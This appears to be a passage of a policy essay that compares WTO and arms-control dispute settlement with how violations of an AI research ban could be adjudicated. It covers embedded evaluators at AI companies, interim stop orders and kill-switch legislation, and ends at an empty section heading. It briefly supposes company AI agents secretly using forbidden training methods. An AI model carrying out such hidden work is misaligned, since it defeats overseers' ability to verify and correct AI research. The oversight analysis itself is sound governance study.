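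American officials have since broadened the charge, accusing the Appellate Body of creating rights and obligations that no government had accepted. In October 2026 they cited 56 examples from 2000 to 2019. Their complaint is about more than losing, since Kucik reports in *Understanding the Crisis in Geneva* that the United States lost 89% of the cases against it, slightly less than the average of 92%. The content of a ruling does seem to have mattered. Kucik and colleagues found that the United States complied with 38% of dumping rulings that did not extend an earlier interpretation to a new area of law, but with only 18% of those that did.

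The pattern was similar across WTO members. Kucik and colleagues read the Appellate Body's rulings and counted the extensions in each. Their model predicts that 51% of losing governments will comply on time when a ruling contains no extensions, and 23% when it contains about seven. The difference could partly reflect how contentious the cases were, although the estimates control for the subject of the dispute and several other factors.

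Precedent made trade law more precise, as it can in domestic courts, but it may also have made governments less willing to obey that law. Many governments had agreed to vague wording because it left them some freedom, and each new interpretation took some of that freedom away.

The Appellate Body's defenders reply that somebody had to decide what the vague wording meant. Negotiators had often left it vague because they could not agree on anything clearer, and judges with a case to decide could not wait for better wording. Following earlier rulings also made the law more predictable. Governments could in principle have corrected the judges by clarifying the agreements, but the WTO's members seldom agree on changes. Ministers ordered a review of the dispute system to be finished by 1999, then by 2003, and members were still discussing it in 2016. In October 2026, Norway's ambassador said of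 the wider negotiations, "Are we stuck? Yes", according to Trade β Blog's *WTO members regroup in struggle to revive negotiations after long hiatus* (2026).

This deadlock explains well why the judges filled gaps, but it also made their interpretations harder to accept, because governments had almost no way to reverse them. If an American court misreads an AI law, Congress can amend the law. A WTO member that thought the Appellate Body had gone too far could either disobey its rulings or stop it from working.

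### The end of working appeals

A WTO member cannot stop a ruling from taking effect without the winner's consent, but any member can veto the appointment of a judge to the Appellate Body. The United States vetoed new appointments as judges' terms ended, and by December 11, 2019 the Appellate Body had too few members to hear appeals. The WTO's *Dispute settlement* (2023) records that ministers agreed in 2022 to hold talks aimed at a fully functioning system by 2024. All seven seats were already vacant when they agreed to the talks.

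Panels still hear cases, but a losing government can now keep a panel's report from taking legal effect by appealing to a body that has no judges. Some members have therefore agreed to arbitrate appeals among themselves under the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement. The arrangement cannot help a country that wins a case against a government that has not joined, such as the United States.

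On November 24, 2026, Colombia, on behalf of 132 members, proposed for the 102nd time that the WTO start filling the vacancies on its Appellate Body, and the United States again refused (WTO, *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States*, 2026). At the same meeting, the United States blocked Brazil's first request for a panel on new American tariffs.

Even so, governments still use the system. *2025 Had the Most WTO Complaints Since 2019* (2026) reports that they filed more complaints in 2025 than in any year since 2019. A ruling can still help in bargaining. At the November meeting, for example, China and Türkiye asked for more time to settle a dispute over electric vehicles after a panel had already reported on it.

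### What would be different for AI research

When a government removes an illegal tariff, foreign companies can start selling again, though they never recover the lost sales. But a country that stops using a forbidden training method after three years still keeps what it learned.

Retaliation would also work differently under a research ban. Countries often answer a tariff with a tariff, but a country that answered forbidden AI research with forbidden research of its own would add to the danger. It would have to use something else, such as tariffs or limits on chip exports, and somebody would have to decide how much was enough. WTO arbitrators could estimate the value of lost beef sales, but nobody has a reliable way to put a value on a six-month lead in AI.

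Trade adjudicators seldom have to uncover secret conduct. The other side already knew about the American shrimp guidelines, the European beef ban and zeroing, so the parties could argue mainly about what the law meant. An AI tribunal would often first have to find out what a company's agents had done, using records the company controlled. Treaty bodies that look for hidden weapons have more experience with that problem.

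Delays as long as the WTO's would matter much more for AI than for trade. A ruling after 28 months is still useful against a tariff that might otherwise last for decades. In 28 months, an AI company could complete nine consecutive 90-day waiting periods.

An AI treaty could avoid some of these weaknesses. It could require a country to suspend disputed research until the ruling, or impose a penalty that grew from the first day of the violation, so that countries would no longer benefit from delay. But a country could use suspension to halt a rival's harmless research by filing a weak complaint, so a panel might have to hear some evidence before ordering one.

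The treaty could also let a large majority appoint judges, or keep each judge in office until a successor arrived. Either arrangement could have kept the Appellate Body working after 2019, but neither would have made the United States comply with rulings. Of the 38 requests to retaliate that Reich counted between 1995 and 2015, 26 were against the United States and six against the EU. Only one was against a developing country, and none was against China, though China had also faced far fewer adverse rulings. Large economies can more easily ignore a ruling, and the United States is also home to the leading AI companies.

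## How have arms-control treaties settled disputed cases?

Arms-control treaties limit weapons that governments often develop in secret, whereas trade panels mostly judge published laws. Many of these treaties leave each party to decide whether the others have cheated. Some set limits in tons or kilometres, while others forbid whatever serves a hostile purpose, so someone has to judge the purpose.

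### Cruisers of 10,000 tons

In 1922 the United States, Britain, France, Italy and Japan agreed to end an expensive race to build battleships. Their treaty capped each navy's total tonnage of battleships and aircraft carriers (Foreign Relations of the United States, *Conference on the Limitation of Armament*, 1922). It set no total for cruisers, but limited each one to 10,000 tons and guns of no more than 8 inches.

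Navies soon built cruisers to the 10,000-ton maximum, since a navy with 7,000-ton cruisers could expect to lose to one with larger ones. Engvig argues in *The Washington Treaty and the Third Republic* that the treaty shifted attention from battleships to cruisers, aircraft carriers and submarines.

Even a limit in tons needed a definition. American ships carried far more fuel than Italian ones because they had to cross the Pacific, so a limit on loaded weight would have left American ships less weight for guns and armour. Naval Gazing (2018), a naval history blog, explains that the negotiators settled on "standard displacement", which counted a ship's crew, ammunition and stores but left out fuel and spare boiler water. No ship was ever loaded that way, so a foreign observer could only estimate whether one complied.

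The Italian cruiser *Gorizia* displaced about 11,700 tons by this measure. Britain found out by accident in August 1936, when an explosion in a fuel tank sent the ship into dry dock at Gibraltar. British officials concluded it was over the limit but lodged no formal complaint. The treaty had no inspectors and no body to hear a complaint, and Japan had already given notice that it would leave at the end of the year.

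According to Naval Gazing, Japan's Mogami class was probably the worst breach of the tonnage limits. Japan first gave these ships guns of about 6 inches, so that they counted as light cruisers under a later treaty, and fitted 8-inch guns once the treaties no longer bound it.

The limits on the number of battleships held better than the limits on the weight of cruisers. The signatories scrapped dozens of ships, which rivals could check by counting, but rivals had no way to weigh a cruiser.

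### A missile range that nobody could see

In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned all ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The two countries had destroyed their missiles in this range by 1991. *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control* (Podvig and Woolf, 2019) reports that inspections ended in 2001, after which each side had to rely on satellites and other remote sensing.

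In 2013 the United States raised concerns with Russia about a new Russian cruise missile. Neither side disputed the meaning of the treaty's 500-kilometre threshold. The United States said Russia had tested the missile beyond that range from a fixed launcher, then over shorter distances from a mobile one. The first kind of test was legal if the missile was meant for ships or aircraft. The accusation therefore depended on whether the missiles used in the two kinds of test were identical, and Russia apparently insisted that they were not.

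The United States seems to have had convincing evidence, which it shared with some allies but never released to Russia or the public. It did not name the missile, the 9M729, until late 2017. Podvig and Woolf are virtually certain that Russia knew which missile the Americans meant, but the secrecy let Russia say it had no details to respond to.

The treaty had created a Special Verification Commission for such disputes. In November 2016 it met for the first time in 13 years (Reif 2016, *U.S., Russia Discuss INF Disputes*). Both sides raised their complaints but made no progress, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*. The commission consisted of representatives of the two governments, so it could settle a dispute only if both agreed.

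Russia, in turn, complained that armed drones, which barely existed in 1987, met the treaty's definition of a ground-launched cruise missile. Stefanovich (2020) explains that this argument was stronger in the treaty's Russian text, and that drones could serve some of the same purposes as the banned missiles. Russia also objected to American launchers in Europe that it said could fire cruise missiles. The United States rejected both complaints.

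In December 2018 the United States declared Russia in material breach of the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, and the treaty ended in August 2019 after the United States withdrew. Russia still had the disputed missile and had deployed several battalions of it.

### The red box

Russia and the United States had settled a more awkward case in 2007. The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) prohibited adding warheads to existing types of long-range missile. It allowed new types only if they differed substantially from existing ones. Russia needed to replace ageing missiles, so it put several warheads on its single-warhead Topol-M and declared the result a new missile, the RS-24.

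The two missiles were essentially identical, so inspectors needed a way to tell them apart. In START's compliance commission, the two governments agreed that Russia would mark the RS-24's launcher with paint and attach a red box to the front of the missile's container. This satisfied the letter of the treaty, but it also let Russia deploy hundreds of warheads that it could not otherwise have deployed. Podvig and Woolf think one could argue that this was militarily significant. The United States had apparently decided not to make an issue of it.

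Governments could interpret an AI treaty loosely in the same way. If two governments wanted to avoid a dispute, they could agree to treat a much-improved model as an update of the old one, and no waiting period would begin.

### What "tested in an ABM mode" meant

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 restricted defences against long-range nuclear missiles. American and Soviet negotiators feared that if either side built a nationwide defence, the other would build more missiles to overwhelm it. The treaty did not restrict defences against aircraft or short-range missiles, so a country could cheat by building a system able to stop long-range missiles and calling it air defence.

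The treaty therefore prohibited giving other systems the ability to counter "strategic ballistic missiles" and testing those systems "in an ABM mode". The Congressional Research Service's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty Demarcation and Succession Agreements* points out that the treaty defined neither phrase. The United States published its own interpretation in 1972, under which it would object if, for example, an interceptor flew against a target that moved like a strategic missile, or a radar tracked such a target as it fell back through the atmosphere.

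American officials also had a rule of thumb for their own programmes. A test against a target faster than 2 kilometres a second, or at an altitude above 40 kilometres, needed a closer legal review. Crossing either threshold did not automatically make a test illegal, and officials still had to apply the standard to decide.

Questions about Soviet tests went to the Standing Consultative Commission, which was made up of an American and a Soviet delegation and met in Geneva at least twice a year. Its regulations required private meetings and allowed it to publish its proceedings only if both commissioners agreed.

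An early dispute concerned the radar of the SA-5, a Soviet anti-aircraft system. In 1973 and 1974 the United States saw signs that the radar was tracking strategic missiles in flight. The Soviets might have been taking a first step towards an illegal missile defence, or they might only have been using the radar to measure their own missile tests, which was legal. According to a State Department report in the record of a 1979 U.S. Senate hearing, the Soviets denied testing any air-defence radar in an ABM mode. The activity stopped shortly afterwards, without the commission having to decide what "in an ABM mode" meant or the Soviets having to admit anything.

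Other complaints ended similarly. New Soviet silos turned out to house launch controls instead of missiles, although the United States first considered the question in 1973 and did not close it until 1977. The Soviets admitted missing a deadline for dismantling 41 old launchers and agreed to finish dismantling them before more of the replacement submarines began sea trials. The United States changed how it used large shelters over its silos after the Soviets complained that they blocked the view from space.

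Privacy made such concessions easier, but it left outsiders with little reason to trust the results. One participant in the Senate hearing complained that the public was "left hanging", because people tend to believe a specific charge if they hear only a general reply. The American commissioner also testified that the Soviets made sure both sides faced about the same number of complaints. The number of complaints would therefore have been weak evidence of who was cheating.

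A separate 1972 agreement on offensive missiles restricted "heavy" ones, but the Soviets refused to agree on what size counted as heavy. The United States announced its own definition, under which a missile was heavy if its volume was "significantly greater" than that of the largest existing light one. The Soviets rejected this definition and deployed the SS-19, which was big enough to alarm the Americans, but they accepted that it did not violate the agreement. The two sides defined "heavy" by weight in a 1979 treaty, which never entered into force. Amodei's proposed waiting period also depends on the words "significantly greater", though an agency with power over the companies could impose its own reading.

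### From a phrase to numbers

In November 1978 the commission agreed on criteria for "tested in an ABM mode". The criteria were still secret in 2000, so outsiders could not check a government's conclusions against them.

The Standing Consultative Commission (1985) added an understanding much closer to a rule, under which neither side would launch strategic missiles towards a test range, or interceptors from it, while air-defence equipment at the range was operating. An observer then only had to establish that a radar was on, rather than argue about what it was doing during a test.

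This progress happened during an otherwise poor period for the commission. Everard's *Arms Control Discourse* describes how the Reagan administration heavily downplayed the commission's role between 1981 and 1985, while public accusations of Soviet cheating made useful talks harder. President Reagan also wanted a space-based missile defence that the treaty seemed to forbid. According to the National Security Archive's *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972*, administration lawyers "strained" to find a permissive reading. That reading became official policy until the Clinton administration returned to the narrow one, though the treaty's text never changed.

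By the 1990s, changes in missile technology had made the original phrase hard to apply. The 1972 negotiators had counted some submarine missiles with a range of 1,400 kilometres as strategic, because a submarine could approach the enemy's coast. Both countries had since retired those missiles, and China had a land-based missile that could fly 3,500 kilometres. After Iraq fired short-range missiles at Israel and Saudi Arabia in 1991, the United States wanted better regional defences. If 1,400 kilometres still marked the boundary, testing a defence against the Chinese missile could count as testing in an ABM mode.

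Talks on a new boundary began in 1993. The United States proposed restricting only interceptors that had destroyed a target travelling faster than 5 kilometres a second. The Chinese missile reached about 5, while modern strategic missiles reached at least 7. Russia wanted a limit of 3 for both targets and interceptors. The interceptor limit would have stopped two Navy designs that flew at more than 4 but allowed the Army's leading system, which flew at about 2.8. Each side's proposed limits reflected which weapons it wanted to permit.

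The agreements they signed in 1997 combined the two proposals. The table shows how they treated a regional defence system.

| Interceptor's speed | Target no faster than 5 km a second, with a range of no more than 3,500 km | Faster or longer-range target |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 3 km a second | Legal | Outside the safe harbour, so the 1978 criteria applied |
| Over 3 km a second | Each country judged its own system | Forbidden |

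The agreements thus gave slower interceptors a safe harbour, but the old standard still applied to the most capable regional defences. They banned all space-based interceptors because permitted and prohibited types would have been too hard to tell apart.

Numbers came so late partly because there was no judge to impose them. Both governments had to agree on any clarification of the phrase, and the side that was ahead in a technology usually preferred a looser limit. For years neither government much needed a clarification, because regional defences were too weak to raise the question. When the United States did need one, domestic politics slowed it down. In 1995 Republicans in Congress asked President Clinton to suspend the talks, and some senators opposed any agreement that would prolong the treaty.

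The Clinton administration never submitted the agreements to the Senate, and they did not take effect. Twenty-five years of clarification had made the ABM Treaty more precise but had not given either country a reason to stay in it, and in 2002 the United States left so that it could build a national missile defence.

### The radar at Krasnoyarsk

The same treaty contained a more precise obligation, which the Soviet Union plainly broke. Any new radar for early warning of missile attack had to be on the edge of the country and face outwards, so that it could not guide a defence of the interior. In the early 1980s the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was building one near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, hundreds of kilometres from the nearest border.

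The Soviets said the Krasnoyarsk radar was for tracking objects in space, which was legal, and proposed a definition of the country's "periphery" that would have included the site. They also accused the United States of building illegal radars in Greenland and Britain, a charge that Podvig and Woolf think had some technical merit. In 1987 three members of Congress visited the site. They found the radar's location and direction inconsistent with the treaty and doubted it would be much use for tracking objects in space, but they largely agreed that it was unsuitable for guiding missile defences.

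The violation therefore had little military value, yet the United States refused to compromise. *National Security Decision Directive 313* (Foreign Relations of the United States) instructed American negotiators at the treaty's 1988 review to get the Soviets to dismantle the radar. When a Soviet negotiator suggested modifying it instead, the American "gave no slack", according to a message in *Editorial Note* (Foreign Relations of the United States). *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says* (Los Angeles Times) reported that Washington was considering declaring a material breach, which would have given it legal grounds to end the treaty.

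In September 1989, six years after the United States first raised the matter, President Gorbachev agreed to dismantle the radar. The commission helped establish the facts but did not decide the case. American officials had reportedly warned that the Senate might not approve START while the radar stood, and Gorbachev wanted the treaty more than the radar.

### Chemicals and their purposes

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, defines chemical weapons by their purpose rather than banning all dangerous chemicals, because industry needs many of them. Manufacturers use phosgene, which killed thousands of soldiers in the First World War, to make plastics. The convention treats any toxic chemical as a weapon unless it is intended for a permitted use, such as industry or medicine, and its type and quantity are consistent with that use.

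The last condition lets an inspector check something besides a stated intention. Suppose a factory says it makes pesticide and sells ten tonnes a year. If it makes a hundred tonnes of an ingredient when ten would be enough, the owner has to explain the other ninety. A regulator could similarly ask an AI company why its agents used 5,000 processor-hours on a safety experiment that seemed to need 500.

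The convention also lists particular chemicals in three schedules and sets precise obligations for them. A country may hold no more than one tonne in total of the most dangerous group, which includes sarin and mustard gas. Factories that make more than 30 tonnes a year of a chemical in the third group, which includes phosgene, must declare it. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) can compare these declarations with what they find.

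Chlorine is too common to be on any of the lists, but the purpose test still makes it illegal to use as a weapon. The test also prohibited the nerve agent used to poison the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in England in March 2018, although the agent was not yet listed. Members voted in November 2019 to add agents of that family to the lists. Nobody had a duty to declare them until the change took effect in June 2020, 27 months after the poisoning.

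By July 2023, members of the Chemical Weapons Convention had destroyed all the chemical weapons they had declared, about 72,000 tonnes. Undeclared weapons were harder to deal with. Any member can demand a challenge inspection of any site in another member country at short notice, and the OPCW's executive council can stop it only by a three-quarters vote within 12 hours. Yet no member requested one in the convention's first 25 years. An accuser might have to reveal a spy or a satellite's abilities, and would be embarrassed if inspectors found nothing. The accused country could also demand an inspection in return.

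Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people and the United States threatened air strikes. It gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals within a year, but chemical attacks continued. In 2017 Russia used its UN Security Council veto to end an investigation that had been naming those responsible. OPCW members then voted in June 2018 to let the organisation itself identify the attackers in Syria. In April 2020 its investigators blamed the Syrian air force for three attacks in March 2017, two with sarin and one with chlorine. In April 2021, four years after those attacks, members suspended Syria's right to vote, a very small penalty compared with the attacks.

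### The same test without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, uses much the same purpose test. It bans biological agents of types and in quantities "that have no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". But it has no inspectorate and no lists of quantities to declare.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then greatly expanded its secret weapons programme. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The United States raised its suspicions in 1980. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and no outside body had the power to investigate. President Yeltsin acknowledged the military's responsibility only in 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed.

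A member can complain to the Security Council, but the Soviet Union could have vetoed any investigation there. In 2022, Russia became the first country to use this procedure, accusing the United States and Ukraine of running a weapons programme in Ukrainian laboratories. Only Russia and China voted for an investigation. The United States, Britain and France voted against it, and the Council's other ten members abstained.

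Negotiators spent more than six years on a system of inspections for biological weapons, but the United States rejected it in 2001. American officials argued that it would miss cheating and expose companies' commercial secrets and the country's biological defences. AI companies would probably make the same objection.

The chemical and biological weapons conventions differ partly because of their inspectorates and partly because of the weapons they cover. A chemical weapons programme needs tonnes of material, whereas a few microbes can multiply into a dangerous stock in days, so a limit on the quantity of microbes would mean little. A trained model is more like the microbes, because someone who steals or hides a single copy can make as many more as the available chips can run.

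### Iran under a limit and a judgement

In 2015 Iran accepted numerical limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. For 15 years it could not enrich uranium above 3.67% or hold more than 300 kilograms of enriched uranium gas (202.8 kilograms of uranium). Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) measured both.

The United States left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018 and restored its sanctions. Iran responded by openly breaking the deal's limits. In June 2019 it announced that it would exceed the limit on its enriched uranium stockpile within ten days, and on July 1 inspectors confirmed that it had about 205 kilograms. A week later it exceeded the 3.67% enrichment limit, and nobody had to debate whether either breach had occurred.

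The Iran nuclear deal let any remaining party restore UN sanctions by refusing to extend sanctions relief, so Russia and China could not protect Iran with a veto. Britain, France and Germany began this process only in August 2025, six years after the first breach. By then Iran had more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, much closer to the level of about 90% used in weapons than the deal allowed. Sanctions returned in September, though Russia and China denied that this had any legal effect.

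Iran also has a more general duty to declare its nuclear material and use it only peacefully. The IAEA's 35-government board decides whether a country has complied, and no fixed number of failures automatically counts as non-compliance. Iran's secret enrichment plant became public in 2002, and by late 2003 inspectors had described many years of undeclared work. The board did not find Iran in non-compliance until September 2005, partly because European governments were negotiating with Iran. UN sanctions followed in December 2006.

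The board treated South Korea more leniently. In 2004 South Korea admitted that scientists had secretly enriched a fraction of a gram of uranium, some of it to 77%. The board expressed serious concern but made no finding of non-compliance. The tiny scale of the Korean work and the government's cooperation were good reasons to distinguish the cases. But a country less friendly with most of the board might reasonably wonder whether it would be treated the same way.

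On June 12, 2025 the board found Iran in non-compliance again, by 19 votes to 3 with 11 abstentions, mainly because Iran had failed for years to explain traces of uranium at undeclared sites. Israel began bombing Iran the next day, and the United States joined in on June 22. Iran then suspended cooperation with the inspectors. In November 2025 the board demanded that Iran account for its enriched uranium, which inspectors had been unable to verify for five months. The bombing had damaged Iran's enrichment plants and ended the regular measurements that made the numerical limits easy to check.

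### Form or power?

The table compares the main disputes. For those without a formal decision, it gives the time until the accused country stopped or conceded, or the treaty ended.

| Dispute | Obligation | How others found out | Time to a decision or outcome | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian cruiser | 10,000 tons | An accident | None | None |
| SA-5 radar | No testing "in an ABM mode" | Remote monitoring | Soon after the complaint | Activity stopped |
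| Krasnoyarsk radar | On the periphery, facing out | Remote monitoring | 6 years | Soviets agreed to dismantle it |
| RS-24 missile | No extra warheads on an old type | Russia declared it | Under a year | A red box |
| 9M729 missile | No ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | Secret intelligence | 6 years | Treaty ended |
| Anthrax at Sverdlovsk | Peaceful purposes only | Deaths near a laboratory | 12 years | An admission |
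| Syrian attacks of 2017 | No chemical weapons | International investigation | 3 years | Loss of vote a year later |
| Iran's stockpile in 2019 | 300 kilograms | Inspectors | Days | UN sanctions after 6 years |
| Iran's secret work before 2003 | Declare material, use it peacefully | Exiles, then inspectors | 3 years | UN sanctions a year later |

Precise limits did not reliably produce faster decisions. Inspectors confirmed Iran's 2019 breach in days because they were already weighing the uranium. The range limit at issue in the dispute over Russia's 9M729 missile was equally exact, but nobody outside Russia could openly measure the missile's range, and the dispute lasted as long as the one over the Krasnoyarsk radar. Whether both sides can observe what the treaty limits seems to matter more. Both sides could see the radar, which was the size of a large building and couldn't be moved, so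 the Soviets had to argue about its purpose instead of its location.

The form of the obligation explains even less about the consequences. The Soviets gave up the Krasnoyarsk radar, the United States tolerated the RS-24, and the dispute over the 9M729 ended a treaty, although exact limits applied to all three. The danger of each system doesn't explain the outcomes either, since the radar was probably the least useful of the three. Podvig and Woolf conclude that the main factor is whether the parties are committed to arms control as a way of protecting themselves. That fits these cases well, though such commitment is easier to recognise after a dispute than to predict.

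CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), a historical survey from a Washington research group, gives more weight to the form of a rule. It argues that arms control can work only if every state knows exactly where the limits are, and gives the bans on poison gas and blinding lasers as examples. But it also argues that whether states want a ban depends most on the weapon's military value. Governments can easily write a clear ban on something they barely need. The laser ban, for instance, still lets armies dazzle enemies temporarily. Clear rules may therefore owe some of their apparent success to prohibiting things that were easy to give up, and few governments see the lead in AI that way.

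Power also determines who can escape a judgement. Syria lost its vote and Iran came under sanctions, but no treaty body penalised the Soviet Union, Russia or the United States in these disputes. Their rivals could only bargain, threaten to withdraw from the treaty, or carry out that threat. A research ban would have to bind the United States and China, both of which can veto Security Council action.

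If those two governments did want a ban to last, its form would affect how well they could reassure each other. The draft AI treaty limits training runs, which take place in large, conspicuous buildings, although inspectors would still need access to learn what the chips were doing. The treaty's ban on certain research would produce disputes more like the one over the 9M729. An intelligence agency might learn from a source inside a foreign laboratory that AI agents were testing a forbidden training method. To prove it, the agency would have to reveal enough about the method to identify the source, and perhaps enough for other laboratories to copy the method.

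## Who would decide cases about AI research, and would the decisions be accepted?

Suppose an employee reports that an AI company let its agents use a new model on day 40 of a 90-day waiting period, and the company replies that the agents were only filtering training data. To settle the case, somebody has to find out which model the agents ran and what they did with it. Somebody also has to decide whether filtering data "enhances" a later model. An engineer with access to the company's logs might answer the factual question in an afternoon. But the engineer has no special insight into what the legislature meant by "enhance", and another engineer might read the word differently in the next case.

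A drafter could give both jobs to one body or divide them among several. The options include ordinary courts, a licensing agency, evaluators who work inside companies and report to an agency, and an international body.

### Four possible deciders

An American court can appoint its own expert, question a company's staff under oath, keep trade secrets out of the public record, and order the company to hand over documents. Federal judges serve for life, so neither a company nor a new president can remove one for an unwelcome ruling. But a judge can act only after somebody sues, and a federal civil case that goes to trial commonly takes more than two years. Even one year would be long in this industry. Anthropic had Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, Mythos 5 in June and Mythos 5.2 in November, so a lawsuit over the first would have been about seven months old when its second successor appeared.

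A licensing agency can require records before anything goes wrong, employ its own engineers and issue an order within a day. But it may not be able to punish a company without going to court. The Supreme Court held in *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024) that a person the Securities and Exchange Commission wants to fine for fraud has a right to a jury, and AI companies would probably claim the same right.

An agency would also need people and methods that hardly exist yet. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a regulatory proposal from OpenAI and finds that it gives far more detail on how federal law would override state law than on how to measure models, define thresholds or set up assessment bodies.

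Evaluators inside a company could watch the work as it happened, so they could see more than a court or agency, and sooner. They would be well placed to establish facts, but neither they nor the agency receiving their reports could issue orders unless a law authorized it.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty describes an international version. Under *Article IX*, each country would have an agency that penalises forbidden research. International staff could interview researchers, place auditors in high-risk organisations, and monitor the jobs and whereabouts of people who used to do restricted work. That might be practical, since the head of an Amazon AI lab, quoted in a note to the article, said in 2025 that he would trust fewer than 150 people with a giant computing budget to develop a frontier model. It would also seriously intrude on people who had done nothing wrong.

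Governments might also reject such inspections for fear of exposing secrets, as the United States did with biological weapons. *Treaty-Following AI* proposes reducing the need for inspection by having governments use AI agents designed to refuse any instruction that would breach a treaty. The agents would have to interpret the treaty, so the article also considers special tribunals. Using such agents to uphold a research ban would mean relying on the judgment of AI systems whose reliability is itself in doubt.

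| Decider | Evidence it could see | How fast it could act | Who appoints it | Who can overrule it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Court | What it orders the parties to disclose | Days for a temporary order, often years for a judgment | The president, with the Senate's approval | Higher courts, or Congress by changing the law |
| Licensing agency | Whatever the law makes companies supply | A day for a stop order, months for a full review | Usually the president, with the Senate's approval | Courts, and in practice often the president |
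| Embedded evaluators | Logs, documents and staff, while work is under way | Hours to report an incident, weeks to assess a programme | At present the company, but a law could let an agency assign them | The agency they report to |
| International body | What member governments let it see | Months or years | Member governments | Member governments, by voting or by ignoring it |

The last row may understate the problem. As the trade cases showed, one powerful government can also stop a tribunal from working.

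### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators "employee-like access", and compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety promises, report incidents and examine how it trained its models. By October, Anthropic had given six METR employees company equipment and desks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). This is more access than METR had when it reviewed an Anthropic risk report earlier, using private evidence that consisted of documents Anthropic shared, its written answers, and interviews with key employees. With an employee's access, evaluators can also find problems that nobody thought to mention to them.

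The blogger SE Gyges (2026) answers no in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. SE Gyges adds that METR has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke, and too few people. Bot Mutiny reports that the October assessment occupied the equivalent of only about two and a half full-time staff.

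Despite its friendships, METR publicly doubted whether Anthropic was still below its own warning threshold. The objection about authority is harder to answer, because a company can dismiss evaluators it invited if it dislikes their findings, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its government supervisors.

Even evaluators with legal authority may not get the information they need. JPMorgan had dozens of government examiners on site in 2012 when its London traders lost more than $6 billion, and a Senate inquiry found that the bank had kept important information from the examiners.

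How evaluators are chosen may matter as much as their legal powers. Anthropic's proposed legislation would require companies to hire at least one evaluator with no financial ties to them. The Decoder reports that the proposal would also create a system for rating and assigning evaluators, to prevent companies from picking the most lenient one, a practice called "evaluator shopping".

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat supports this idea. Factories there normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors reported a suspicious number of readings just below the legal limit. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), worked with the state regulator to change the system for about half of 473 factories. They assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund and rechecked some of their readings.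 These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories responded by polluting less. Audits of AI research would be harder to check than chimney readings, which anyone can repeat the next day, because two honest experts may disagree about how much AI has sped up a company's research. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, says in the EconoTimes article that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access.

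The cost could also be high. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that Anthropic and Accenture, a consulting firm, each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years, or at least $400 million a year combined. Anthropic also acknowledges that there are no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it, and no settled way to fund them. The rules Anthropic proposes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* could apply to a company with $500 million in AI revenue. A company that size would have to share evaluators with others or get public help.

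Evaluators might also leak secrets, deliberately or by moving to a competitor. A 2002 court judgment against Microsoft addressed a similar fear by setting up a committee of three software experts, who could inspect Microsoft's source code and question its staff under a duty of confidentiality. The government chose one member, Microsoft chose another, and those two chose the third. Nobody could use the committee's findings as evidence in court. This gave Microsoft less reason to hide things from the committee, but the government had to prove any violation from other sources. An AI law would face the same trade-off, because engineers will be careful about what they tell evaluators if the evaluators' reports can send an engineer to prison.

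### Stopping work before the facts are clear

A court or agency can reduce the harm from slow decisions with an interim order, which stops the disputed conduct while the case continues. If waiting for a hearing would cause serious harm, a federal judge can issue a 14-day order without hearing the other side. To get a longer order, the applicant must usually show that it will probably win the case and will otherwise suffer harm that money cannot repair. The judge also considers the harm to the other side and the public interest.

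A private company that obtains such an order normally has to deposit money to compensate the other side if the order turns out to be a mistake. The federal government does not have to, so an AI company that it wrongly stopped would generally bear the loss.

Suppose a stop costs a company $20 million a day, and there is a 5% chance that its project is dangerous. A 30-day stop costs $600 million and has a 95% chance of achieving nothing, so the expected waste is $570 million. The stop is still worthwhile if a dangerous project would do more than $11.4 billion of damage. If the investigation takes a year, that threshold rises to about $139 billion. A temporary stop is therefore much easier to justify when evaluators can establish the facts quickly.

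A more limited order would also reduce the burden. The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in July, would let the homeland security secretary order a slowdown or shutdown of an AI system that could cause a catastrophe. According to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026), the government's response would depend on the severity of the incident, and developers would have to preserve records for investigators. In a research dispute, the mildest order might keep a new model out of training experiments but let staff test it for faults.

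Compensation would be fairer to a company that had done nothing wrong, but an agency that paid for every mistake from its own budget might hesitate in an emergency. Congress could pay from a common fund instead. The agency would then have little reason to lift an order promptly, so Congress could also make each order lapse after 30 days unless the agency persuaded a judge to extend it.

### Two models withdrawn in June 2026

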